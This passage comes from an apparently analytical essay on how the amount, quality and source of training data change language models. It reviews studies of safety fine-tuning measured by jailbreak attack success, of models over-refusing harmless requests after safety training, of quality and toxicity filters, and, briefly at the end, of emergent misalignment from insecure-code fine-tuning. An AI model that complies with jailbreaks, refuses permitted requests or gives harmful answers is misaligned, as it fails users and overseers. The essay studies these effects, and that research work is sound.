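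Because the score includes the model's own answer, the same rule will usually pick different examples for different models. Copying the examples the rule picked for Llama is therefore a different intervention from applying the rule to a new model.

To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 safety examples per run. The next table gives attack success rates, averaged over the tasks and three sets of harmful requests. BeaverTails is another public safety dataset.

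| Safety data (1% in every row but the first) | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20.24% | 19.06% | 78.75% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.23% | 50.08% | 88.31% |
| BeaverTails, refusals balanced by type of harm | 27.89% | 22.65% | 71.72% |
| BeaverTails, highest scores | 13.70% | 12.29% | 62.43% |
| Aegis, random | 7.50% | 13.77% | 37.77% |
| Aegis, refusals balanced by type of harm | 6.04% | 5.65% | 32.90% |
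| Aegis, highest scores | 4.31% | 4.64% | 29.96% |
| Aegis, longest responses | 53.74% | 57.25% | 83.11% |

With "1% safety data", Llama's attack success rate could thus be anywhere from 4.31% to 59.23%. (Another table in the paper gives 17.19% instead of 13.70%, which would not change the order of the rows.) Llama was almost three times as likely to comply with a harmful request after fine-tuning with the random BeaverTails examples as after fine-tuning with no safety data.

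Some answers in BeaverTails comply with the harmful request. For example, when someone asks how to slip an insect into another person's food, the answer starts to explain the easiest way. Training on such examples is unlikely to make a model safer. The highest-scoring set contains only refusals, while the random set was apparently unfiltered, so the gap between 59.23% and 13.70% does not reflect difficulty alone.

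The rows for balanced refusals help separate the two influences. Their examples are also all refusals of harmful requests, but the selection ignores what the model would have answered. For Llama with BeaverTails, filtering for refusals and balancing the topics lowered the rate by 31 percentage points, and choosing refusals by score lowered it by another 14. Difficulty therefore seems to matter, but perhaps less than the comparison with random examples suggests.

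A team can legitimately exclude the random BeaverTails examples on the grounds that they weren't really safety data, because it can check whether an answer refuses before training anything. The exclusion would be circular if the only evidence for it were the bad result, as in Sofia's argument with Omar. But "more safety data" is still ambiguous after the exclusion. Even the balanced refusals from BeaverTails left Llama less safe than no safety data did, at 27.89% against 20.24%, while balanced refusals from Aegis brought the rate down to 6.04%.

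The outcome also depends on the task. Random BeaverTails examples raised Llama's attack success rate from 16% to 79% when the task was a commonsense reasoning test, but left it at 14% when the task was translation. The effect of 1% safety data on task accuracy is nearly determinate, since accuracy usually changed by no more than about two percentage points whichever safety examples the researchers added.

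*DataRx* also varied the amount of safety data, using school mathematics as the task, and found that the effect depended on where the examples came from and how many were added. Models became less safe as the share of randomly drawn BeaverTails examples grew. A small amount of Aegis data sharply lowered the attack success rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The researchers suggest that the model may overfit to the limited range of risks in the selected examples. Lower attack success generally came with more false refusals.

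### Harmless examples in the same training set

The effect of a safety example can also depend on the harmless examples around it. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* tests this with two Llama models. The researchers had each model answer 5,000 jailbreak prompts 64 times each, and used a vote of three classifiers to label each answer harmful or safe. They kept the prompts that sometimes but not always produced a harmful answer, which left 2,388 prompts for the 8-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, they picked one of the model's safe answers as the response to imitate.

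They then trained the model on either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half. To separate the effect of the jailbreak prompts from that of extra training, they also trained a control on the same number of ordinary harmless requests. In two further runs, they kept the jailbreak prompts in the same order and followed each one with a harmless lookalike, which is written like a jailbreak but asks for something innocent.

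| Further training of Llama-3-8B | Complied with jailbreaks | Refused harmless lookalikes | Refused plain harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| ordinary harmless requests (control) | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| hardest half with lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| random half with lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

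Training only on jailbreak prompts made the model refuse most harmless lookalikes and about a third of plain harmless requests. Additional training alone can't explain this, since the control's refusals of lookalikes rose by only 10 percentage points, compared with 61 for the hardest half. Adding lookalikes reversed much of the increase in refusals but let slightly more jailbreaks succeed. The added examples also doubled the run's length, but a control of the same length refused 30.5% of the lookalikes, about as many as the shorter control.

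If a team doesn't count lookalikes as safety data, it could describe any of the four runs with jailbreak prompts as using "1,194 safety examples", but the refusal rate for lookalikes in these runs ranges from 30% to 84%.

The effect of using harder jailbreak prompts depends on whether the training data also includes lookalikes. Without lookalikes, the hardest half beat the random half on jailbreaks by one percentage point on the larger model and was no better on the smaller one. With lookalikes, it beat the random half by about three points on both models, but it also led the larger model to refuse 49% of the lookalikes, compared with 30% for the random half. The researchers suggest that a mixture of easier and harder jailbreaks may teach the model finer distinctions. They list only one seed, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

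This complicates the advice to choose hard examples. In its main comparison, *DataRx* ranks safety sets by attack success and task accuracy, and a set can do well on both while making the model refuse many more harmless requests. Random selection also means somewhat different things in the two studies. In the jailbreak experiment, even the random half contains only prompts that had succeeded against the model at least once in 64 attempts, so the easiest examples are missing from both sides of the comparison.

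The kind of harmless example also matters. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to refuse the harmless parts of harmful requests along with the harmful parts. For example, a request for help with making a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". A model trained to refuse this request may also refuse others that contain those phrases, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers.

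GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rewrote each harmful training request so that nothing harmful remained. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and retrieving them. Before safety training, a Llama model whose publisher had removed its safety behaviour refused 4% of these rewritten requests. After training on only the harmful requests and refusals, it refused every rewritten request. Even when harmless examples had 80% of the weight in the training objective, it refused 71%. Paraphrases that kept less of the original wording produced fewer refusals, down to 45% for the vaguest.

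Adjusting the 80% weight is also a way of changing the amount of safety data. Xue and colleagues multiply the error on the harmful part by a number α and the error on the harmless part by 1 − α. Lowering α reduces the influence of the safety examples without removing any of them. Two teams with identical files can therefore train very different models if they choose different values of α.

Xue and colleagues then paired the same harmful data with either about 22,000 general harmless examples from Alpaca or 248 harmless examples that they built from the refusal triggers. The refusal rates below average their published figures over five sets of harmless requests, and the attack success rates average them over three sets of harmful ones.

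| | Llama: refused harmless | Llama: attack success | Qwen: refused harmless | Qwen: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before safety training | 6.5% | 83.4% | 3.9% | 85.5% |
| with 22,000 general examples | 89.6% | 0.5% | 67.5% | 0.3% |
| with 248 matched examples | 28.5% | 4.4% | 28.5% | 3.2% |

With the general examples, the Llama model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, but with the matched examples it refused 1%. The paper states that the matched examples bring refusals below their starting level, but the figures don't support this, since 28.5% is far above 6.5% and 3.9%.

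The two harmless sets differ in both size and kind, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching. But the size difference makes the result more surprising, because on the dosage view 22,000 harmless examples should dilute the refusals much more than 248 would, and the model should refuse less. A run with 248 randomly chosen Alpaca examples would show how much of the improvement comes from matching. Kim and Kim also used Alpaca for their general examples, so their rates of harmless compliance might have been higher with matched examples.

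### Disagreement between safety measures

How researchers measure safety can affect whether a change in safety data appears to help. Xue and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", and count an attack as successful if no such phrase appears. This works reasonably well for models that learned stock refusals. But Kim and Kim trained a model only on rationales, and when asked how to blow up a house, it replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous, and gave no instructions. A search for stock phrases could count this reply as a successful attack, so models trained only on rationales could look less safe than they are.

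Kim and Kim instead used a language model as the judge, and it correctly judged 98% of 120 test answers to harmful requests. They gave it different rules for harmful and harmless requests. An answer that begins with a refusal but then helps counts as compliance if the request is harmful and as a refusal if it is harmless. Each rule is strict about the failure it is meant to catch, but a model that habitually apologises before helping will score badly on both tests.

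These rules give substantially different compliance rates. When the Llama model trained on rationales answered harmless XSTest prompts, its compliance rate was 81% under the lenient rule, 71% under the strict rule and 74% according to human raters. On OKTest, a similar set of prompts, the figures were 75%, 60% and 58%, in the same order. The strict rule is closer to the human verdicts on both sets. But Kim and Kim report lenient figures for this model only. Models trained on stock refusals may more often apologise before helping. If so, a lenient rule would narrow the gap between the response forms.

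The apparent loss of safety from dropping the refusal also depends on the judge. With the main judge, the Llama model trained on rationales complied with 6% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, compared with 2% for the model trained on refusals followed by rationales. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the rates were 2% and 0%. For Mistral, the rates were 6% and 0% with the main judge, and both were 0% with GPT-5.1. The gains on harmless prompts were almost the same with either judge, so they are the more reliable finding.

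Two sets of harmful requests can give opposite results, even with the same judges. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, the longer control run on the smaller Llama model contained only ordinary harmless requests. Afterwards, the model complied with fewer of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak (15.7%, down from 20.1%) but more of the plainly harmful requests in ClearHarm (16.6%, up from 8.0%). A team that used only one of these sets would have concluded that harmless training data makes the model safer or less safe, depending on the set.

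### Whether the amount matters on average

Even so, some of the evidence supports the view that the amount of safety data matters on average. Going from no safety data to some had a large effect in Xue and colleagues' experiment, where unaligned models complied with more than 80% of harmful requests before training and fewer than 5% afterwards, whichever harmless examples accompanied the safety data. When Kim and Kim compared 256 with 2,048 safety examples, the larger set led to more false refusals on XSTest for every model and response form. The same was true on OKTest, except for Llama trained only on rationales, whose compliance rose from 60% to 62%.

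The reply is weaker for models that already refuse most harmful requests, because safety data can then lower or raise the attack success rate. An average exists in that case too, but it depends on which datasets people use. Take the figures for Llama from *DataRx*, and let q be the probability that a team draws its 1% at random from BeaverTails and not from Aegis. The expected attack success rate is

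7.50% + 51.73% × q,

and without safety data it is 20.24%. Adding 1% safety data therefore makes the model safer on average if q is below about 0.25 and less safe if it is above. As with the doctor who might raise either kind of cholesterol, two people who disagree about common practice would disagree about whether the intervention helps.

The size of an average effect can be misleading in the same way, even when its direction is clear. On Llama, going from 256 to 2,048 safety examples lowered harmless compliance on XSTest by 32 percentage points for bare refusals, 4 for refusals followed by rationales and 1 for rationales alone. If each form is equally likely, the average drop is about 12 points, which is not close to any of the three results. About 89% of the responses in Bianchi and colleagues' original dataset are refusals followed by rationales, so a developer who uses that dataset unchanged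 should expect a drop near 4 points. The average would overstate that drop by about 8 points, and it would understate the drop for a developer who writes one-line refusals by about 20.

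## Higher-quality data: what a quality filter selects

Unlike the number of safety examples, data quality has to be judged rather than counted. Pretraining collections contain far too many documents for people to read, so developers usually leave that judgement to a quality filter. When researchers report training a model on "higher-quality data", they often mean documents that a program scored highly.

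### From reference set to kept documents

The most common kind of filter relies on a classifier. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examine how it works. The developer starts with two collections. One is the pool, a huge and mostly unsorted crawl of the web. The other is the reference set, a small collection of documents that the developer treats as good. Their pool is RedPajama-V2, which has 32 trillion tokens, and their reference sets range from about 2,250 school science questions to 6.3 million web pages about mathematics. The procedure has four steps:

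1. An embedding model converts each document into a list of numbers (384 in their experiments), so that similar documents get similar lists.
2. The developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the pool, to tell which collection a document came from. Nait Saada and colleagues use logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the 384 numbers and converts it into a value between 0 and 1.
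3. The classifier gives each document in the pool a score, which estimates how likely the document is to have come from the reference set. Developers call this score the document's quality.
4. The developer keeps the fraction k of the pool with the highest scores, such as the top 10%, and trains the language model on it.

The classifier is trained without a definition of quality, so it learns whatever distinguishes the two collections, which could be their subject, style, formatting or length. Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers from language models, as the reference set. Its texts are shorter than those in the web pool, and short documents got higher scores. This bias disappeared only when they trained the classifier on pool documents of similar length.

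Developers' choices of reference set have also changed. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports that for GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and a collection of web pages, and for LLaMA, Meta used pages that Wikipedia cites. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the reference set for DCLM, a popular public dataset, as a mixture of synthetic instructions with responses and top-rated answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Developers who use the DCLM filter therefore select documents that resemble helpful answers, rather than encyclopaedia articles or books as before.

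### The score as a ratio

The score also depends on the pool. Let p_HQ(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the reference set, and p_LQ(x) the probability of drawing it from the pool (HQ and LQ stand for high and low quality). Half of the classifier's training documents come from each collection, so by Bayes' rule the probability that x came from the reference set is

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x)).

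An ideal classifier would output exactly this value. Dividing the top and bottom by p_LQ(x) gives

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x).

The score increases with the ratio r, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by r. A document scores highly if it is much more typical of the reference set than of the pool; being typical of the reference set isn't enough.

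Suppose that a reference set and two pools contain only three kinds of page, in these invented proportions:

| | Reference set | Raw web crawl | Ratio for the crawl | Forum-heavy pool | Ratio for the forum-heavy pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tutorials | 60% | 10% | 6 | 10% | 6 |
| questions with answers | 38% | 5% | 7.6 | 60% | 0.63 |
| advertisements | 2% | 85% | 0.02 | 30% | 0.07 |

In the raw crawl, question-and-answer pages have the highest ratio and a score of 0.88, and a filter that keeps the top 5% keeps only these pages. In the forum-heavy pool, the same pages score 0.39 because they are more common there, and the top 5% consists entirely of tutorials. Two teams with the same reference set and the same k could therefore train on different kinds of text while both accurately reporting that they kept the best 5%.

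Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, changed the negative examples, which are the documents that the classifier learns to score low. Normally these are a random sample of the pool. In one version, the researchers instead took documents that an earlier classifier had placed between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Such documents tend to be fluent but uninformative. They also varied the language of the reference set and the fraction kept, and trained a model with 1 billion weights on 103 billion tokens of French web text each time. The table shows average accuracy on eight French benchmarks:

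| Filter | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 39.5% |
| French reference set, top 10% | 40.9% |
| French reference set, harder negatives, top 10% | 41.7% |
| Nordic-language reference set, top 10% | 41.5% |
| reference set in many languages, top 10% | 40.6% |
| reference set in many languages, top 15% | 42.1% |

All five filters helped, but the choice of filter mattered about as much as using one at all. The weakest filtered model beat the unfiltered model by 1.1 percentage points, and the best filtered model beat the weakest by 1.5.

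Some of these differences may be noise. Turki and colleagues found that drawing a different random sample of documents to train the classifier could shift French accuracy by 0.8 points, as much as the gain from harder negatives. The gain from keeping 15% rather than 10% is about twice that size. The Nordic result is odd because that classifier was trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic documents and never on French ones. Turki and colleagues say they can't tell whether it learned something general about good writing or only formatting that the reference documents share across languages.

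### Better benchmark scores, worse fit to the reference set

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether a filter improves a model by making the training data more like the reference set. Using models with 350 million weights, they filtered the same pool with several reference sets and many values of k. They then measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, and loss on the reference set, meaning how badly the model predicted its text.

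With most reference sets, accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter kept a smaller fraction of the pool. This was true of OpenOrca, of a collection of knowledge-rich web text called KnowledgePile, of a mixture like the one behind DCLM, and of ARC-Easy questions themselves, which gave the best accuracy of all. But with openwebmath, a collection of mathematical web pages, accuracy dipped when the fraction became too small, probably because the strictest selection was too specialised. The effect of stricter filtering can therefore depend on the reference set, even for a single benchmark.

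As the filter became stricter, however, the loss on the reference set fell steadily only when that set was ARC-Easy. For the other reference sets, it fell and then rose again. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters improved the benchmark score but produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool did.

The invented raw crawl shows how this can happen. If the filter keeps the top 15%, it keeps all the question-and-answer pages and all the tutorials. The filtered set is then one-third questions and answers and two-thirds tutorials, which is close to the reference set. If it keeps only the top 5%, it drops all the tutorials, which make up 60% of the reference set. A model trained on the remaining pages would have trouble predicting tutorials.

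The general relation follows from writing the distribution of the kept documents as a reweighted version of the reference set:

p_kept(x) = w(x) × p_HQ(x), where w(x) is proportional to 1/r(x) if r(x) ≥ τ, and zero otherwise.

Here τ is the lowest ratio that gets a document into the top fraction k. Raising τ removes from the training data every kind of document that is only moderately more common in the reference set than in the pool, so the filter in effect discards part of the reference set as well as part of the pool.

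To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues sorted the documents of KnowledgePile by score and divided them into tenths. As k decreased, the loss on the highest-scoring tenth fell steadily, while the loss on the lowest-scoring tenth rose sharply. They argue that doing worse on the lowest tenths is an advantage, because the pool is very noisy and the reference documents that most resemble the pool are probably the worst. Fine-tuning a model with 1.3 billion weights gave this some support. Training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, while training on the same number of tokens from the whole collection did not.

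They also compared the filter with importance sampling, which draws documents from the pool so that the result matches the reference set as closely as possible. With OpenOrca as the reference set, either method could be described as selecting data to resemble OpenOrca, but importance sampling gave a lower loss on OpenOrca, while the filter gave higher benchmark accuracy. When ARC-Easy was both the reference set and the test, importance sampling gave both a lower loss and higher accuracy. Matching the reference set closely therefore helps when the developer wants the model to be good at that set, but helps less when the set is only a stand-in for good text.

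Another experiment addresses the common belief that developers filter only because they have too few reference documents to train on. Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the pool, which was enough to train a model without repeating documents. They then filtered the pool again, using this 20% as the reference set, and kept the top 1%. The model trained on the refiltered data reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for the model trained directly on the large reference set.

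The experiment supports a narrower claim than the one they draw from it, that filtered data can beat the high-quality set itself even when that set is plentiful. The ample reference set was a fifth of a web crawl, which was less carefully prepared than OpenOrca, so the experiment compares a mild filter with a mild filter followed by a strict one. It didn't test an ample supply of real OpenOrca text, but it does show that two large datasets drawn from the same pool, with the same original reference set, can both be called "high-quality" and still produce noticeably different models.

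### Data-conditioning

A high score might still measure something that deserves the name of quality. Nait Saada and colleagues propose a test. Suppose one dataset is clean and another is dirty. One would normally expect a model to do best on dirty text after training on dirty text, since that is what the test contains. If the clean data is better in a strong sense, however, a model trained on it should do better even on the dirty test. They call this property data-conditioning. In symbols, the clean data is better conditioned than the dirty data if

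L(model trained on clean, dirty) ≤ L(model trained on dirty, dirty),

where L(model, test) is the model's loss on the test text, and both models train on the same number of samples.

A perfect training procedure with enough dirty text would find the weights that minimise the loss on dirty text, and no other training data could improve on that. Clean data can give a lower loss on dirty text only because real training is imperfect and stops after a limited number of steps, and a model may learn the language faster from well-formed text. The definition therefore depends on the training procedure and how long training runs.

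They first tried the test on artificial noise. They took ordinary documents and, with probability k, shuffled all the tokens in a document into random order. They trained one model at each level of shuffling and tested every model at every level. Training on less shuffled text generally gave a lower loss, whatever the level of shuffling in the test text. The main exception was training on text with no shuffling at all, perhaps because such a model has no shuffled documents to learn from. The pattern was largely the same for models with between 125 million and 1.3 billion weights, though it became narrower with more training data.

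They then replaced the level of shuffling with the classifier's score, using OpenOrca as the reference set, and the pattern disappeared. Training on higher-scoring documents didn't generally help with lower-scoring ones. When they divided the pool into bands by score, training on the middle bands worked better than training on either end. Models trained on documents with average scores predicted the top 5% better than a model trained on the top 5% did. Nait Saada and colleagues suggest that the middle bands may be more diverse.

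This is good evidence that the score doesn't simply rank training data from worse to better. It seems to track similarity in style or subject, and a model trained on one style gets no general advantage in predicting another. A developer who switches from mid-scoring to top-scoring data is replacing one kind of text with another, much as a doctor who raises HDL while lowering LDL is replacing one kind of cholesterol with another.

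The test measures loss on text, and the same scores do predict benchmark accuracy, so the result doesn't show that filters fail. A different reference set might also do better than the one tested. The result doesn't rule out a single measure of quality either, since the amount of shuffling nearly qualifies as one. But shuffling is only one kind of damage, and the experimenters controlled it. Real web pages can be repetitive, false, badly formatted or full of advertising, and one page can be better than another in some of these respects and worse in others.

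### Competing definitions

*Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (Seto, ter Hoeve et al., 2025) identifies three main definitions of quality in earlier work: fluent language, long-form text, and informative text with educational content. A text can meet one definition but not another. For example, a fluent legal notice can teach nothing, and a short forum answer can be informative.

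Two definitions of quality have become especially common for English. The DCLM filter selects text that resembles instructions and answers. FineWeb-Edu, another public dataset, uses educational value, as *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) explains. FineWeb-Edu's developers had a large language model rate sample pages from 0 to 5 on this measure and trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings.

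Seto and colleagues compared the two definitions on French web text. They used the same multilingual embedding model and type of classifier, and changed only the labelled English documents used to train the classifier. They then trained models with 1.3 billion weights for 30,000 steps and measured their average accuracy on six tests of science and everyday reasoning, translated into French. Filtering with the classifier trained on the DCLM examples gave higher accuracy than using unfiltered data, but filtering with the one trained on the FineWeb-Edu ratings did not.

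The comparison does not fairly test educational value as a criterion. Seto and colleagues counted every page rated at least 2 as good, while FineWeb-Edu's usual threshold is 3, and they point out that the lower threshold may have let in worse pages. Educational value may also be harder for a simple classifier to recognise than the format of an answer, and the original FineWeb-Edu classifier was much larger. The experiment does show that a developer can adopt an accepted definition of quality, apply a standard method and get no gain, even though another accepted definition would have produced one.

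In the same study, FineWeb-Edu is the high-quality data in experiments with English, French and German, and an older web collection called mC4 is the low-quality data. In an experiment with Chinese, FineWeb-Edu is the low-quality data, and a Chinese educational dataset is the high-quality data. Seto and colleagues explain that FineWeb-Edu covers fewer of the topics in CMMLU, the Chinese test they used. The relabelling is reasonable, but it makes quality depend on how well a dataset fits a test.

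Nait Saada and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their comparisons, no reference set was best on every benchmark. The DCLM mixture was a good all-round choice, while KnowledgePile was better suited to tests of factual knowledge such as ARC.

A filter may also be a poor measure of the quality it is meant to select. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones. If the scores measured only educational content, they should have stayed about the same.

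| Classifier | Average rise in score after rewriting | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 0.43 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 0.41 | 1.18 | 1.59 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.30 | 1.19 | 1.49 |

At a threshold of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the documents would have failed in their original form but passed after rewriting, depending on the classifier. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined. They warn that someone could rewrite propaganda in the same way to get it into training data.

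Part of the problem lies in the ratings that the classifiers imitate. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 documents, three students per document, by the same criteria as the language model. The students' ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. But the researchers had deliberately chosen documents whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

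The study didn't train any models on the documents, so it is unclear whether the changed decisions would do any harm. Other developers rewrite web pages in Wikipedia style to get more use out of poor text. If a model learns more from a fact in tidy prose than from the same fact on a messy page, the higher score is wrong as a measure of educational content but correctly predicts that the tidy version is better for training. A developer who wants to know whether educational content helps would still be misled, because the filter changes style and content together.

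### The case for quality filters

None of this has stopped developers from using quality filters, and they have good reason to continue. The filters reliably improve the kinds of benchmark for which developers choose them. In their main experiments, Seto and colleagues used the DCLM examples to select the top 10% of web text in three languages, and trained a separate model with 1.3 billion weights on each selection for 200,000 steps. The table shows average accuracy on the six science and reasoning tests in the model's own language:

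| Pool | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama2, French | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| RedPajama2, German | 48.3% | 49.9% |
| FineWeb2, French | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| FineWeb2, German | 49.8% | 52.5% |
| FineWeb2, Chinese | 51.4% | 53.1% |

The gain is between 1.5 and 2.7 points in all five cases, even though FineWeb2's developers had already cleaned that pool with simpler rules. Filtering also saved computation, since the French model trained on filtered text needed only about 40,000 steps to reach the accuracy that the model trained on unfiltered text reached after 200,000. But the filter can be too strict. When Seto and colleagues kept only the top 5% of the French RedPajama2 text, they had to repeat documents, and accuracy fell back to 49.3%.

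Turki and colleagues found gains in Spanish and Chinese as well as in French. They also cite an earlier finding that models trained on FineWeb-Edu matched models trained on 350 billion tokens of raw English text while using a tenth as many tokens. These results support the general claim that moderately strict filtering raises accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning when the reference set consists of explanations and answers and the pool is ordinary web text. The size of the gain varies, so the effect isn't strictly determinate, but its direction is consistent enough for a developer to act on.

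Developers can compare filters before choosing one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that tested several quality classifiers against the DCLM filter as a baseline. Checking how well each classifier agreed with other quality judgements produced the same ranking of classifiers as training experiments, which take more compute. The developer sorts the collection into tiers and shows the model more from the higher ones, rather than simply discarding low-scoring documents. This is another way of giving a training set "higher quality", and it makes the classifier's ranking of documents matter across the whole range of scores.

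One objection is that the filters improve benchmark scores by selecting text that resembles the benchmarks. Nait Saada and colleagues found that, as k decreased, the selected documents moved closer to benchmark questions in the embedding space. They conclude that developers should see the filter only as a way to align training data with evaluations. This isn't necessarily a criticism if the evaluations represent what users want. For example, training data full of clear answers about science helps a model answer a user's question about photosynthesis.

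The objection matters more for skills that the benchmarks leave out. In Turki and colleagues' French experiments, the standard French filter raised accuracy on a translated test of academic knowledge from 26.3% to 29.3%, but lowered it from 48.8% to 47.5% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

Seto and colleagues report a sharper contrast. They trained bilingual models on the same English data and either ordinary French web text or educational English pages that a program had translated into French:

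| French tests | Ordinary web text | Translated educational text |
|---|---|---|
| science and everyday reasoning | 52.2% | 54.2% |
| academic knowledge (MMLU) | 29.4% | 31.1% |
| logical relations between sentences | 39.7% | 42.1% |
| FrenchBench, including grammar and vocabulary | 60.2% | 54.5% |
| regional knowledge | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| average | 42.7% | 42.3% |

The educational text appears to be of higher quality in the first three rows and of lower quality in the next two. Translation probably explains part of the difference, because machine-translated pages are likely to contain less natural French and less about French-speaking countries. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of educational content, but it does show that a dataset's apparent quality can depend on which tests a developer includes in the average.

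### Toxicity and later processing

Longpre and colleagues found that filtering for quality made a model's language more toxic, the opposite of what a developer might expect. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each, changing one aspect of the data at a time. For quality, they used the classifier behind Google's PaLM model, whose reference set consists of Wikipedia, books and selected websites, and tried four thresholds. For toxicity, they used Perspective API, a program trained on online comments that scores text for insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on people's identity.

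Removing low-quality documents improved performance on most tasks, including question answering, even though it left less text to train on, but it also made the models produce more toxic text. Removing toxic documents made the models produce less toxic text but weakened their performance on other tasks. Whether the quality filter counts as an improvement therefore depends on whether the outcome measured is question answering or toxic output.

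This seems to happen because the two scores measure nearly unrelated things. In these datasets, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than those with low ones. Books help explain this because they had the longest and most readable documents and many of the highest-quality ones, but also the most toxic ones. A filter whose reference set includes books will keep text that resembles novels, including its violence, sex and swearing. With a different reference set, such as the instructions and answers behind DCLM, the side effect might be smaller or absent. The experiments used only one quality classifier, so they can't show whether this is true.

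Toxic text is usually the clearest example of low-quality data, but its effect on a model's toxicity can reverse once developers intervene in the finished model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 1 billion weights on C4, a cleaned web collection, and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 the same, raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, and trained each mixture twice with different seeds.

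The models produced more toxic text the more 4chan data they were trained on. Li and colleagues then applied inference-time intervention, which finds a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the activations away from it while the model writes. After this intervention, models trained on some 4chan data produced less toxic text than models trained on none, but toxicity rose again when the training data included too much 4chan.

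Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has separate dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value near 1 means that one can't shift the model along direction i without also disturbing some other concept. In a toy model with 12 patterns and only 4 dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, which fell as they added more examples of it. By analogy, a model that has rarely seen toxic text may have no distinct direction for toxicity, so pushing against it does little good or damages other abilities. In line with this, simple classifiers could read toxicity from the internal numbers of the model with 25% 4chan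 data slightly more accurately than from those of the model with none.

The 4chan posts are bad data for a developer who releases the base model as it is, but a moderate amount of them is good data for one who will steer the model away from toxicity whenever it runs. Similarly, the documents about misbehaving AI systems that Tice and colleagues spread throughout pretraining reduced misalignment only after safety training. Judging a pretraining filter by testing the base model is therefore risky if further training or steering will follow.

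The 4chan result has several limitations. The models were small and trained on only about 20 to 26 billion tokens. The posts were added to the C4 data, so models with more 4chan data also trained for longer. 4chan differs from C4 in style and subject as well as in toxicity, and adding the same amount of polite forum text instead would help to separate these influences. The benefit also lasts only while the steering is in place. Anyone who obtains the model and removes the steering has a more toxic model than if the 4chan posts had been left out.

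"Toxic data" is a coarse description too. In the collection that Longpre and colleagues studied, books scored highest for toxicity, while Li and colleagues used forum posts. A developer who applies the same toxicity threshold to both may remove novels from one and insults from the other. The effects of removing the novels would be a poor guide to the effects of removing the insults.

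## Training examples with the same content but a different context or source

A developer could try to avoid this problem with narrower labels, such as "novels with violent scenes" instead of "toxic data", but in several experiments, datasets with the same narrow label had very different effects. The datasets being compared contained the same insecure code requested for different reasons, the same answers preceded by different instructions, or similar lists of numbers written by different models. The researchers don't present these experiments as tests of a coarse variable, but the experiments work as such tests because the content label stays the same while something else changes.

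### Insecure code with and without a reason

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. In each of their 6,000 examples, a user asks for help with a programming task and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reprints an example in which the code should accept only a company's own web addresses, but checks them so loosely that an attacker's address could pass.

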